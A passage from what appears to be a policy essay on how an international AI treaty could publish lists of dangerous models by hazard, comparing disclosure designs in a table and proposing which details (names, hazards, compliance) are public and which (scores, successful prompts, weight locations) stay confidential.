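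Finally, drafters could name each tier after its hazard. "Listed for cyberattack" sounds less like an award than "Tier 3" or "frontier class". It also doesn't obviously rank a model above or below one listed for biological weapons. A company could still boast about being listed for cyberattack to customers who want that ability, or about appearing on more lists than its competitors.

| Design | Temptation to score high | Reputational check on low scores | Warning to the public | Help to thieves |
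|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of tiers, published at once | Strong | Strongest | Immediate | Most |
| Public criteria, confidential entries | Weak, unless entries leak | Weak | Only through totals | Little |
| Publication after a delay | Moderate | Moderate | Late | Less, as other models catch up |
| Publication of duties met | Weak | Weak | Says little about the danger | Little, if the certificate covers every tier |
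| Public list by hazard | Moderate for cyberattack, weak for weapons | Moderate | Immediate and specific | Some, for obscure models |

A treaty can set different publication rules for different models. When a developer releases a listed model, the secretariat should publish its name, the hazard and whether the developer has met its duties, because users need the warning and thieves already know the model exists. EU law requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. Exact scores, successful prompts and the location of the weights should stay confidential.

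Other members should get a confidential notice of an unreleased model at once, and the public should learn of it on release or after a year, whichever comes first. Without a deadline, a developer could avoid public scrutiny indefinitely by using its most dangerous model only inside the company. Governments would almost certainly demand an exception for military models, which would then be made public only as part of the yearly totals.
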